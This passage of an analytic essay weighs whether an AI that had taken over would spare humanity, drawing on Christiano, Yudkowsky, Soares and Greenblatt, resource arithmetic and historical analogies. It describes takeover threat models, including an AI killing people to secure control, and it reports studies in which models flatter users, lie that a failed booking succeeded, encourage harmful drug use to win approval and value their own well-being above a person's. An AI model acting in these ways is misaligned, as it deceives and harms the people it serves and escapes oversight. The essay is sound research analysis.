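Later work has mostly looked for a compromise. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the most cautious criterion would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence is a normal part of life. It instead proposes several constraints. One requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't wish things had gone differently. This is close to the final verdict that Carroll and colleagues criticised, so a second constraint limits how far the AI may shift her preferences. It compares them at each moment with the preferences she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor, and caps both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period.

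A cap of this kind would have helped Daniel. Suppose his preferences would not have changed without the AI, but with it they move one unit further from where they started each month. The monthly gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a total budget of 10 runs out after four months. But if his preferences then stopped changing, the gap of 4 would still count against the budget every month. Given enough time, even a small lasting change would exceed any fixed budget, including the change in someone's preferences after learning to read. The constraint therefore suits a product that someone uses for a year better than an AI that looks after humanity indefinitely.

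The baseline would also be hard to define after a takeover, because the AI would already control people's surroundings and there might be no course of events left that counted as what would have happened without it. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for people whose preferences are already changing in harmful ways, as in addiction. It also accepts that which changes count as improvements is a moral question that can't be answered with its mathematics.

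Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied the opposite danger, of an assistant that holds people back. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI that keeps a running average of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile the values that suit the environment keep shifting. In the simplest case, with one user and a steady shift, the user ends up behind by

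(α + λ) / (λ*w*)

steps' worth of change, where α is the strength of the AI's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from the world. With their default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 for someone whom the AI doesn't influence. If α is 0.5, the figure is 120. Faster updating helps. With the original pull and λ at 0.5, the user is only 24 steps behind.

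In this model the AI can only pull people towards their own past, so it could not help them adapt. After a sudden, extreme change in the environment, users under a weak pull recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull stayed badly adapted to the new environment and kept using their assistants heavily. Each assistant still agreed with its user, so the user had no reason to complain, and an AI that waited for an objection would not have noticed the problem.

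### How long asking protects people

On the day of a takeover, an AI that asked people first and stopped when they objected would spare them most of what they fear. Nearly everyone would refuse to die or to become unrecognisable in a single operation. Later refusals would protect them less, because the AI's earlier help would have changed them.

How quickly this happens depends on whether the AI cares what people are like. If it doesn't, their values will drift as they always have. A commenter in the 2023 thread, apparently Christiano, notes that people today benefit from changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes have preferred to avoid. An AI with even a faint preference about what people are like is more dangerous, because a rule that it must stop when they object doesn't forbid it to ask again. If it proposes one change a month and people reject 99% of them, they will still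 accept about twelve in a century.

The wish to stay alive should outlast most other preferences, which helps Christiano's argument, but it could still fade. People might come to want fewer children, and then none. Each generation might be happy with its own decision, and humanity would then end with the consent of everyone the AI asked.

An AI could do better by explaining where the changes will probably lead before making the first one, and asking whether the person wants the whole series. Daniel would probably have refused the fifty changes if he had known the result. Someone in a related forum discussion suggested copying yourself before you start to change and letting the copy veto what you become. Daniel's copy would object by the third change. But a copy that never changes amounts to the *P*₀ rule, and a slave owner's copy from 1700 would presumably have vetoed abolition. If the copy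 is allowed to change too, the AI can lead it through the same changes a little later.

If an AI takes over and honestly asks people what they want, that might be enough to keep those alive at the time safe and recognisably themselves for some decades, provided the AI doesn't much care what they are like. Asking does far less for anyone who cares what their descendants will value in a thousand years, because by then the AI will be asking the descendants what they want.

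## Whether slight caring would buy humans a small share of resources

Asking people what they want and keeping them alive to answer both take resources. Even an AI with a good idea of what people want would have to give up something else it wanted in order to provide it. Christiano's hope for human survival depends on this sacrifice being tiny and on slight caring being enough to make an AI accept it. Most people in the debate agree that the sacrifice would be a tiny share of everything the AI could have, but they disagree about whether an AI would think of it as a share.

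### What sparing people would take

The Earth intercepts a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. Sunlight is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*² by the time it reaches the Earth, whose disc has an area of π*r*², so the Earth's share is *r*²/4*d*². With the Earth's radius *r* at 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun *d* at 150 billion, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky uses this figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), where he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a hole in the collectors and lose that share of the Sun's energy. Powering human bodies alone would take far less. At about 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

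Christiano thought delay mattered much more than sunlight. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth by killing humans. Most of this gain would come from industrialising as fast as possible, which would ruin the human habitat. Keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI down by something like a month, although he thought MIRI's picture of very rapid progress implied hours or days. A delay matters to an AI that wants the whole reachable universe because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. He thought removing human rivals would add little to the gain, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

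Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and in the discussion that followed. He distinguished three ways of keeping people alive.

| What the AI does | Estimated sacrifice | What it would mean for people |
|---|---|---|
| Does most of its growing in space and leaves the Earth habitable | Probably less than a year's delay, or about a billionth of its resources | They could keep their homes and natural surroundings |
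| Moves people into shelters, then wrecks the Earth | Probably less than a month's delay, or well under a billionth | They would keep their bodies but lose almost everything outside the shelters |
| Scans people's brains and runs the copies | Perhaps a trillionth | They might live very well or very badly, and many would regard it as death |

One reader expected the gap between keeping bodies alive and storing copies to be far more than a thousandfold. Greenblatt answered that the two delays might be about the same, since the AI would have to round everyone up in either case. Giving humans a star a few decades later would take less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. An AI that had already accepted the delay would therefore have almost no reason to keep people in cramped shelters, though it might if it cared only that nobody died.

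Greenblatt counts a forced upload as death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. The same reader imagined an AI that offers people a choice between a meagre shelter and a simulated life a thousand times richer. Most might eventually choose the simulation, but the reader called this ambiguous consent at best. Another commenter thought many religious people would find uploading more frightening than ordinary death. An AI could also store the copies and never run them, which Greenblatt agreed amounts to killing people. He expected an AI with any motive to run them to do so, because it would need almost none of its resources.

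### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky wrote the sunlight essay against people who say that AI will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is big. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and that $77 is the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth receives of the Sun's light. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he could buy fewer than three billion things, and there are many more things than that to buy.

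Some people hope that humans could pay for their sunlight through trade, because of comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each makes thirty of both, they work 26 and 50 hours. If Freedonia instead trades thirty buns for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, they get the same food for 25 and 45 hours of work. But the example assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with Sylvania than by taking its land. The weaker party's work may also be worth less than its upkeep. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often didn't cover the cost of their hay.

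Self-interest could restrain an AI in other ways. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers in turn an AI that humans can punish, one that must compete with rivals for what humans produce, one with no rivals, and one with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An AI that had taken effectively all power would be in one of the later cases, where people have the least to bargain with.

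Readers objected that Arnault was a strange example because he does give money away. One commenter under the sunlight essay put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Another noted that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift. A defender replied that an earlier version of the essay had used Bill Gates instead. That version acknowledged his charity but pointed out that he gives for his own purposes and still won't give the money to you.

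The essay explains that the comparison depends almost entirely on the words "if he wanted to". That is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system, but Christiano's argument starts with an AI that does want to spare people, if only slightly. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had written 3,000 words without addressing Christiano's argument.

### From a weight to a share

Whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them any resources depends on the shape of its preferences. With three billion galaxies in reach, as assumed earlier, the AI has about 3 × 10²⁰ stars to allocate.

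With logarithmic preferences, each doubling of the resources devoted to a goal is equally valuable. The AI maximises

Σ *wᵢ* ln *xᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is the number of stars it spends on goal *i* and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. One more star for a goal adds about *wᵢ*/*xᵢ*. The AI can't improve its spending once this is equal for every goal, and that happens when each goal's share of the stars equals its weight. If human preferences have a weight of one trillionth, people get 300 million stars. If the universe turns out to be twice as large, they get 600 million.

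Even this AI might be unable to save people's lives in the way they would like, because doing so takes a minimum amount of resources. If sparing the Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources, a trillionth won't be enough, though it might be just enough to keep people alive as uploads. This fits Christiano's view that people's bodies might die if the AI devotes a trillionth of its resources to them, but needn't if it devotes a billionth.

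Linear preferences give a completely different result. The AI now maximises

Σ *wᵢxᵢ*,

so every star spent on a goal adds *wᵢ*, however many that goal already has. The AI spends everything on the goal with the largest weight. If squiggles have a weight of 0.51 and people 0.49, people get nothing, just as they would with a trillionth.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a case of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) quotes. If only pleasure matters, a superintelligence should turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for people and animals and using the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure. Most people would think this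 a generous share for pleasure. A strict maximiser of pleasure would refuse, because the Milky Way could hold just as much pleasure however many other galaxies there were.

An AI might instead put a fixed value *v* on human survival. If it otherwise wants as many stars as possible, and sparing people would lose it *k* stars worth *c* each, it spares them only if

*v* > *ck*.

One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it wouldn't kill them to get the Sun. But it wouldn't give them a spare star, because it would gain 990 more points by using the star itself.

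This AI probably would not slow its expansion for people's sake, although the commenter expected it to. Even if the delay lost it only a trillionth of its resources, that would be 300 million stars, nearly forty times as many as it would give up to save everyone. In a universe forty times smaller, the same fraction would be few enough stars that the AI would accept the delay and spare them.

An AI might have diminishing returns on some desires but not on others. Suppose it values satisfying human preferences at *a* times the logarithm of the stars it uses for that purpose, but gains *b* for every star it turns into squiggles. It will use *a*/*b* stars for people and the rest for squiggles, so people's share shrinks towards zero as the AI acquires more stars. Yudkowsky thinks something like this is likely. He argues that even if training gave an AI a hundred messy desires, at least one of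 them would probably always benefit from a little more energy.

### Peaches and apples

The longest argument in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was about which of these shapes to expect. One commenter thought it was a fallacy to infer from an AI's slight caring that it would give humans a small percentage of its resources. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, he would buy only peaches, rather than apples 1% of the time. Even if sparing the Earth took only one galaxy out of a billion, he argued, the AI would still want that whole galaxy for something else. He thought slight caring would lead the AI to give up resources only if it had strongly diminishing returns on its other desires or a taste for variety.

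Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming either. He used "slight caring" to mean being willing to devote a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources to something, even after learning that one is extremely rich. The commenter's apples were instead an example of a slight preference, which a large enough opportunity can always outweigh. He granted that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't keep humans, since people merely happened to be using the matter first. But humans often care about other things, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

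The distinction is clear, but it doesn't show that an AI would have the kind of caring Greenblatt described. The commenter accepted that people sometimes behave this way, and that it suits a mind made of many sub-agents. But the commenter thought it a poor description of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions.

Another critic accused Greenblatt of expecting a superintelligence to have human scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a huge gain little more than a small one. For example, people will often pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The critic thought a superintelligence with this tendency would be much worse at many other things. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences might not be close to linear, even if they were otherwise very unlike a human's.

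The charge of scope insensitivity seems to fit an AI that treats a billion galaxies as barely better than one. It applies less well to someone who refuses to kill people for an extra galaxy, who may know how much a galaxy is worth and still think murder is the wrong way to get it. An AI could likewise pursue its main goal as hard as possible while following a rule against killing people for proportionally tiny gains. Such a rule would have little effect on its engineering. Neither side had evidence about whether training would produce such a rule.

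Human behaviour with money may also be a misleading guide. In a comment on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Wei Dai noted that people's satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of their money, partly because they use money as a means to other things and run out of good ways to spend it. That wouldn't apply to an agent spending resources directly on what it ultimately values. Dai was discussing future utilitarians, and thought that giving up a hundred-millionth of their resources would be a much bigger sacrifice for them than it sounds to us. The same reasoning should apply to an AI that values squiggles and can always use more resources to make them.

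The matter needed to support humans can look large in absolute terms but tiny as a share of what is available. In a rough calculation, another commenter supposed that a comfortable life takes a hundred times a person's body weight in matter, or about eight tonnes. As an ideal computer, that matter could do as much in one second as all the world's computers could do in 3 billion years, so he concluded that people with bodies had no chance. But eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only about a thirty-quadrillionth of the Sun's mass, which would be negligible to an AI that values resources by share.

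An AI that does divide its resources among its goals might still have too many goals for humans to survive. If it had a quadrillion equally weighted goals, each would get 300,000 stars. That would be more than enough to support humanity forever, but not enough to justify a delay that lost 300 million stars. The AI would therefore not delay, and people would die in the first month, before it reached any of the stars it would have given them.

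### What could outweigh a slight motive

All the small estimates assume a patient AI. Greenblatt says that slight caring might not save people if a month's delay mattered much more to the AI than a millionth of what it could otherwise have. Even slight impatience would be enough for that. An AI that valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08% by waiting a month, which is more than 800 times a millionth. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

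Competition between AIs could have the same effect. Christiano considered it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that delays for a few days may lose much of its share to the others, even though the delay hardly matters to AIs as a group. Suppose two equally large AI industries each double every week, and one stops growing for four weeks to build shelters. The other is then sixteen times as large, and the share of the one that stopped has fallen from half to about 6%. Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that AIs would learn to coordinate before their industries boiled the oceans.

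In the 2024 thread that reprinted the original exchange, another commenter worried that competition would also eliminate the caring, because AIs would design their successors and the greediest would multiply. Greenblatt replied that an AI could compete as hard as any other and act on its kindness after it had secured its position. This may preserve the kindness, but people would need shelters during the race. He acknowledged that an AI with only a millionth or a billionth of kindness might not be able to spare the resources for them in an all-out race.

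Killing people might also help an AI take over. If it raised the AI's chance of success by just a tenth of a percentage point, that would be worth a thousandth of everything the AI hoped to gain, a million times more than a billionth. Weaker AIs are more dangerous here because they have more to fear from human resistance. Greenblatt thought a takeover might kill most people or almost nobody. He was influenced by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Critics answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI may have no use for them. One critic feared that an AI would start a nuclear war, though Greenblatt guessed that even a large one would kill less than a quarter of humanity. An AI might also need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

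An AI might want to spare people but never act on it. Greenblatt observed that people and organisations rarely do well at tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, because organising anything takes effort. He thought a superintelligence running a vast industrial expansion would probably do better.

### Other small preferences

If a trillionth of an AI's motivation can decide what happens to people, its other equally slight preferences matter too. The commenter who preferred peaches suggested that an AI might want to fill the Earth with intelligent life, make the planet beautiful, maximise obedience to the law, or create endless rewarding work for a personal assistant. Any of these wishes might be as strong as its wish to keep people alive, and several would be easier to fulfil if people were gone.

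Greenblatt replied that an AI could easily keep humans alive while using the Earth for something else. This reply works if the AI wants the planet, but not if it wants something from the people themselves. Such an AI might distort people in the ways Soares feared, or replace them with an imitation that takes fewer resources, much as a plush toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet.

The most frightening possibility is that the AI is also slightly spiteful. Logarithmic preferences would make slight cruelty effective as well as slight kindness, so an AI with a trillionth of each would spend 300 million stars on each. Its kindness would give it a reason not to use existing people as victims, but its cruelty might outweigh that reason, and some survivors might wish they had died. With linear preferences, the AI would spend nothing on either motive unless it was the AI's strongest, and people would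 probably just die.

Greenblatt thought an AI was unlikely to actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. He also thought an AI might mistreat people to threaten someone who cared about them, and that this would probably be worse than death.

### Trade and simulation

An AI could also spare people without caring about them, because someone else might reward it. It might meet aliens who value humans and would trade resources for living ones. Humans who kept control in another branch of history might also offer resources, through the kind of acausal trade that Christiano set aside. Matolcsi proposes that these humans simulate AIs that have just taken over, and give extra planets to those that leave one for their own humans. A newly victorious AI couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation, so it might decide to spare people. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board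 post by Rolf Nelson. Lucius Bushnaq replied that victorious AIs could run simulations of their own to reassure their younger selves, and could devote more resources to this than the humans could. Soares doubted that the surviving humans would have enough to offer. If they survived in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, even a whole universe wouldn't be enough to trade for one star. Greenblatt thought that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to prevent the killing, and that aliens might contribute. How well people were protected would depend on what the trading partners wanted, and some might prefer a frozen specimen to a living civilisation.

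### Putting numbers on it

Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His estimates all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. He gave an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from either caring or trade, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. This makes the chance that the motive would exist and be enough about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). He then allowed for AIs that didn't want to expand quickly and for AIs that cared much more, giving a 30% chance that they would put over a thousandth of their motivation into human survival. This left about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

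He estimated that an active wish to harm people added an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. If expansion didn't kill everyone, he expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. The chance of avoiding all three kinds of extinction is then 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of extinction, close to his overall estimate of 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly 50%.

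Much of the 85% comes from trade. In the comments, Greenblatt later gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If trade gave no protection, and slight caring still failed about one time in five, caring would save most people from industrial expansion only about 28% of the time. He had also become somewhat more pessimistic, and now gave a 35% chance that rapid expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them.

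Others found even this too hopeful. The commenter who had assigned points to people and stars gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have sufficient reason to spare humans, and about a 1% chance that it would care about them because of its training. Soares repeated his view that any weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted. He doubted that trade had better than even odds of saving people, and thought most versions of it would involve something people call death. He and Greenblatt agreed that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future, leaving humans at best something like zoo animals.

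In 2026, John Clark Levin, another writer on AI risk, estimated that about 89% of people would die, in expectation, after an AI takeover. He thought it unlikely that an AI would kill about half of humanity and stop. He argued that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight back desperately, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also expected a rogue AI to be less rational than Greenblatt assumed, because current systems often misbehave when they fall into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even at great risk to itself.

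Levin estimated, across all futures including those without a takeover, a 29% chance that AI would kill everyone or leave only a few people alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of humanity, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. Levin's 89% figure seems to come from counting only the first two outcomes as takeovers. If about half of humanity dies in the second, the calculation is (29 + 4)/37. But an AI could take over and kill hardly anybody, as Christiano hopes a slightly kind one would. If ten of the 63 percentage points were takeovers of that sort, the 89% would fall to about 70%.

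## How people and present AI systems treat those they help

Christiano begins his case with people, who he thinks already devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. That figure seems about right, but people spend much of the money on things the creatures never asked for.

### What people do for animals

*Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) estimated that the world spent $124–143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019. This was about 0.15% of world output, or 1,500 times Christiano's millionth. Most of this money protects species, habitats and landscapes, and individual animals benefit only if their interests coincide with that goal. New Zealand, for example, plans to wipe out its rats, stoats and possums by 2050 so that its native birds can recover. Stoats are weak agents that already exist, but the plan at most reduces their suffering by using traps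 that kill quickly.

Pet owners pay closer attention to individuals. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, according to the American Pet Products Association, and someone who drives a wheezing bulldog to the vet at three in the morning clearly cares about that dog. But the dog wheezes because breeders gave it a flat face to suit people's tastes. In 2022 the French bulldog, which is also flat-faced, overtook the Labrador as the breed most often registered with the American Kennel Club. Caring for a dog while choosing it for a look that harms it comes close to what Soares means by kindness mixed with a wish to influence how others turn out, although many owners don't know about the breathing problems when they choose a puppy.

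Farmed animals get much less. Charities that work for them spend perhaps $300 million a year worldwide, about three millionths of world output. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens, and Alison Mood and colleagues estimate that between 78 billion and 171 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019. The $300 million comes to about a seventh of a cent per animal. That figure excludes what farmers and shoppers pay because of welfare laws, so people probably spend at least Christiano's millionth even if one counts only efforts to give farmed animals better lives.

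Christiano allowed that people kill cows when it meaningfully serves another goal, which presumably includes eating them. Male chicks are a harder case for his view. Hatcheries kill roughly seven billion of them a year, usually within a day of hatching, because they can't lay eggs and belong to breeds that put on little meat. Machines can now detect a chick's sex inside the egg, which adds a cent or two to the price of each egg sold. For somebody who eats 200 eggs a year, that is about $3, or a ten-thousandth of an income of $30,000. Somebody who cared enough to give up a millionth of their income could still decline to pay this, since it is a hundred times as much. Germany banned the killing in 2022, so some people do accept the extra cost. But hatcheries can comply by destroying the male eggs before they hatch, which may prevent suffering and certainly makes people more comfortable, but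 doesn't satisfy any chick's preferences.

Older research on hens is better evidence for Christiano's view. In 1965 a committee advising the British government recommended against fine wire floors in hens' cages because it thought they would hurt the birds' feet. Hughes and Black let hens choose in 1973 and found that they preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended. Later experimenters found that a hen about to lay will work as hard to reach a nest as she will to reach food after several hours without eating. Since 2012 the European Union has required hens' cages to include a nest, a perch and litter. People tested what hens wanted, learned that they had guessed wrong about the floors, and eventually wrote some of the hens' preferences into law. This is roughly how Christiano says helpers behave, although nobody acted on the preference hens presumably have not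 to be slaughtered.

### Residential schools

The families whose children Canada sent to residential schools could comment on a plan, as could the creatures in Christiano's story, though animals can't. Between the 1880s and the 1990s, about 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children attended these schools, which the government funded and churches mostly ran. Teachers punished children for speaking their own languages and set out to turn them into English- or French-speaking Christians. Officials and missionaries presented this as help. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded a similar school in the United States, said in 1892 that the aim was to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man".

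Some parents hid their children, and others petitioned for schools closer to home. In 1920 the government gave itself the power to make attendance compulsory, and parents who resisted risked fines or jail. Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer of the department responsible, had reported in 1907 that tuberculosis was killing pupils at an appalling rate, but the government declined to pay for most of the reforms he wanted. Researchers have since identified more than 4,000 children who died. In 2015 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the system cultural genocide.

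A missionary who believed that an unbaptised child would go to hell could reason about her parents much as Yudkowsky reasons about Fred, who asks for the wrong box because he is mistaken about which one holds the diamond. The missionary would think that the parents would agree to the baptism if they knew what he knew, and he would see their refusal only as a sign of how badly they needed his help. This is the danger Soares describes, and people who can speak still face it when a helper treats their objections as mistakes.

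Christiano has a partial answer. The Canadian government also wanted Indigenous land and an end to its treaty obligations, whereas the stronger party in his hopeful scenario has no reason to interfere. But some of the missionaries had little to gain and were sincerely trying to do good. Canada did close the schools, and it apologised in 2008, though by then former pupils had votes, lawyers and a settlement worth billions of dollars.

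The schools tried to produce adults who would approve of what had happened to them. Some former pupils told the commission that they were grateful for their education, but a great many described abuse, hunger and coming home unable to talk to their grandparents. The schools had changed these children a good deal but left them able to resent it. A superintelligence might change people so thoroughly that they lost that ability.

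### Peoples who refuse contact

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian government agents went into the Amazon to attract isolated groups with gifts of metal tools, and often brought diseases to which those groups had no immunity. The Panará numbered several hundred when agents contacted them in 1973, and only 79 two years later. In 1987, at the urging of field agents such as Sydney Possuelo, the Indigenous affairs agency FUNAI reversed this policy. Its staff now map where isolated groups live, try to keep outsiders off the land, and make contact only if a group seeks it or faces serious danger.

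One man in the state of Rondônia lived alone after settlers killed the rest of his people. FUNAI agents tried for years to reach him, but he avoided them and once shot one of them with an arrow. They stopped trying, protected about 80 square kilometres of forest around him, and left tools and seeds where he could find them. He died there in 2022. The policy also lets people change their minds. In 2014 a small group near the Peruvian border chose to approach a village, and a medical team treated the group for flu.

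Under this policy, the agency acts much like Christiano's ordinary helper, who offers something, notices that the recipients don't want it, and does something else. The policy has also taken more than a trivial effort. The Javari Valley, where more isolated groups live than anywhere else, covers about 1% of Brazil, and miners, loggers and poachers keep trying to get in. But the agency adopted the policy only after a great many people had died, and if an AI made similar mistakes in its first few decades, humanity might not survive them.

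Soares's doubts apply here too, because people who have never heard of vaccines can't decide whether they want them. In *Science* in 2015, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued that most isolated groups are too small and exposed to survive indefinitely, and that carefully planned contact, with doctors present, would save lives. Defenders of the policy cite the results of earlier planned contacts. The only way to find out what an isolated people would choose with full information is to contact them.

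Officials in both Canada and Brazil believed they were helping, and those who eventually accepted a refusal did less harm. Since humans include both kinds of helper, their example is weak evidence about which kind an AI would resemble.

### Advice that people enjoy

Many people now get personal advice from chatbots, and researchers can compare how much users like the advice with how it affects them. Much of this research concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear.

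*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of people's conduct. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

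Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat, with a model that validated them or one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who received validation rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model again. In another experiment, telling people that a human had written the advice made them trust it more, but the flattery had about the same effect on them whoever they thought had written it.

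Validation served a momentary wish to feel justified, but people's considered preference was probably for an impartial opinion, because they often praised the flattering model as objective, fair or honest. The size of the harm is less certain because the experiments compared validation with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Part of the gap may come from the critical model making people more apologetic.

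Christiano's ordinary helper would have trouble here, because these people liked the help.

### What users approved of and what they regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in everyday use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and the team used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that should express the user's own values.

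Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as those in which Claude might confirm a delusion, made up about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Users gave lower ratings when they realised that something had gone wrong. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people acted against their own values in this way received ratings well below average. But when users came to believe something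 false, most went on believing it, and their ratings stayed above average.

This difference supports Soares. Approval revealed the mistake as long as people still held the standards that made it one. Once a conversation had changed their beliefs, their approval was very weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, a system that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, and used the preference model to select the best of several answers to each. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the rest. On this point, the training signal did little to favour the user's considered preference over the momentary wish.

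The study measures potential for harm much better than actual harm. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they will have missed anyone who later regretted Claude's advice and never mentioned it. They will also have flagged some people who would be content, on reflection, to leave a decision to Claude.

### Training an AI to win approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI learns directly from users' approval. They trained a small Meta model on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

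In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some responded well when it encouraged them to do things that would harm them, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage this. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice.

In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the model's later answers more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. This resembles the rule of satisfying whatever preferences a person has at the time, because the model served a momentary wish that it had helped to create. Micah Carroll, who led the study with Marcus Williams, also led the theoretical work on AI systems that can change people's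 preferences.

The obvious remedies worked badly. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips. When they had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice, but the finding is a good reason not to treat an AI's professed concern for people as proof that it cares about them.

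Williams and colleagues experimented without real users and deliberately made the feedback easy to exploit. Their experiment therefore shows what training on approval can do, but provides little evidence of how often commercial training has the same effect.

### How models weigh different people

A chatbot's manner with its user reveals little about how much weight it gives to everyone else. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They scored the outcomes so that a model chose the higher-scoring outcome in a pair more reliably when the gap between the scores was wider. The scores predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models', and the largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time.

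To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives and *a* and *b* depend on the country. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Such rates are very sensitive to small differences in the scores. If two countries have the same *a*, the model is indifferent between *N*₁ lives in the first and *N*₂ in the second when

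*N*₁/*N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*).

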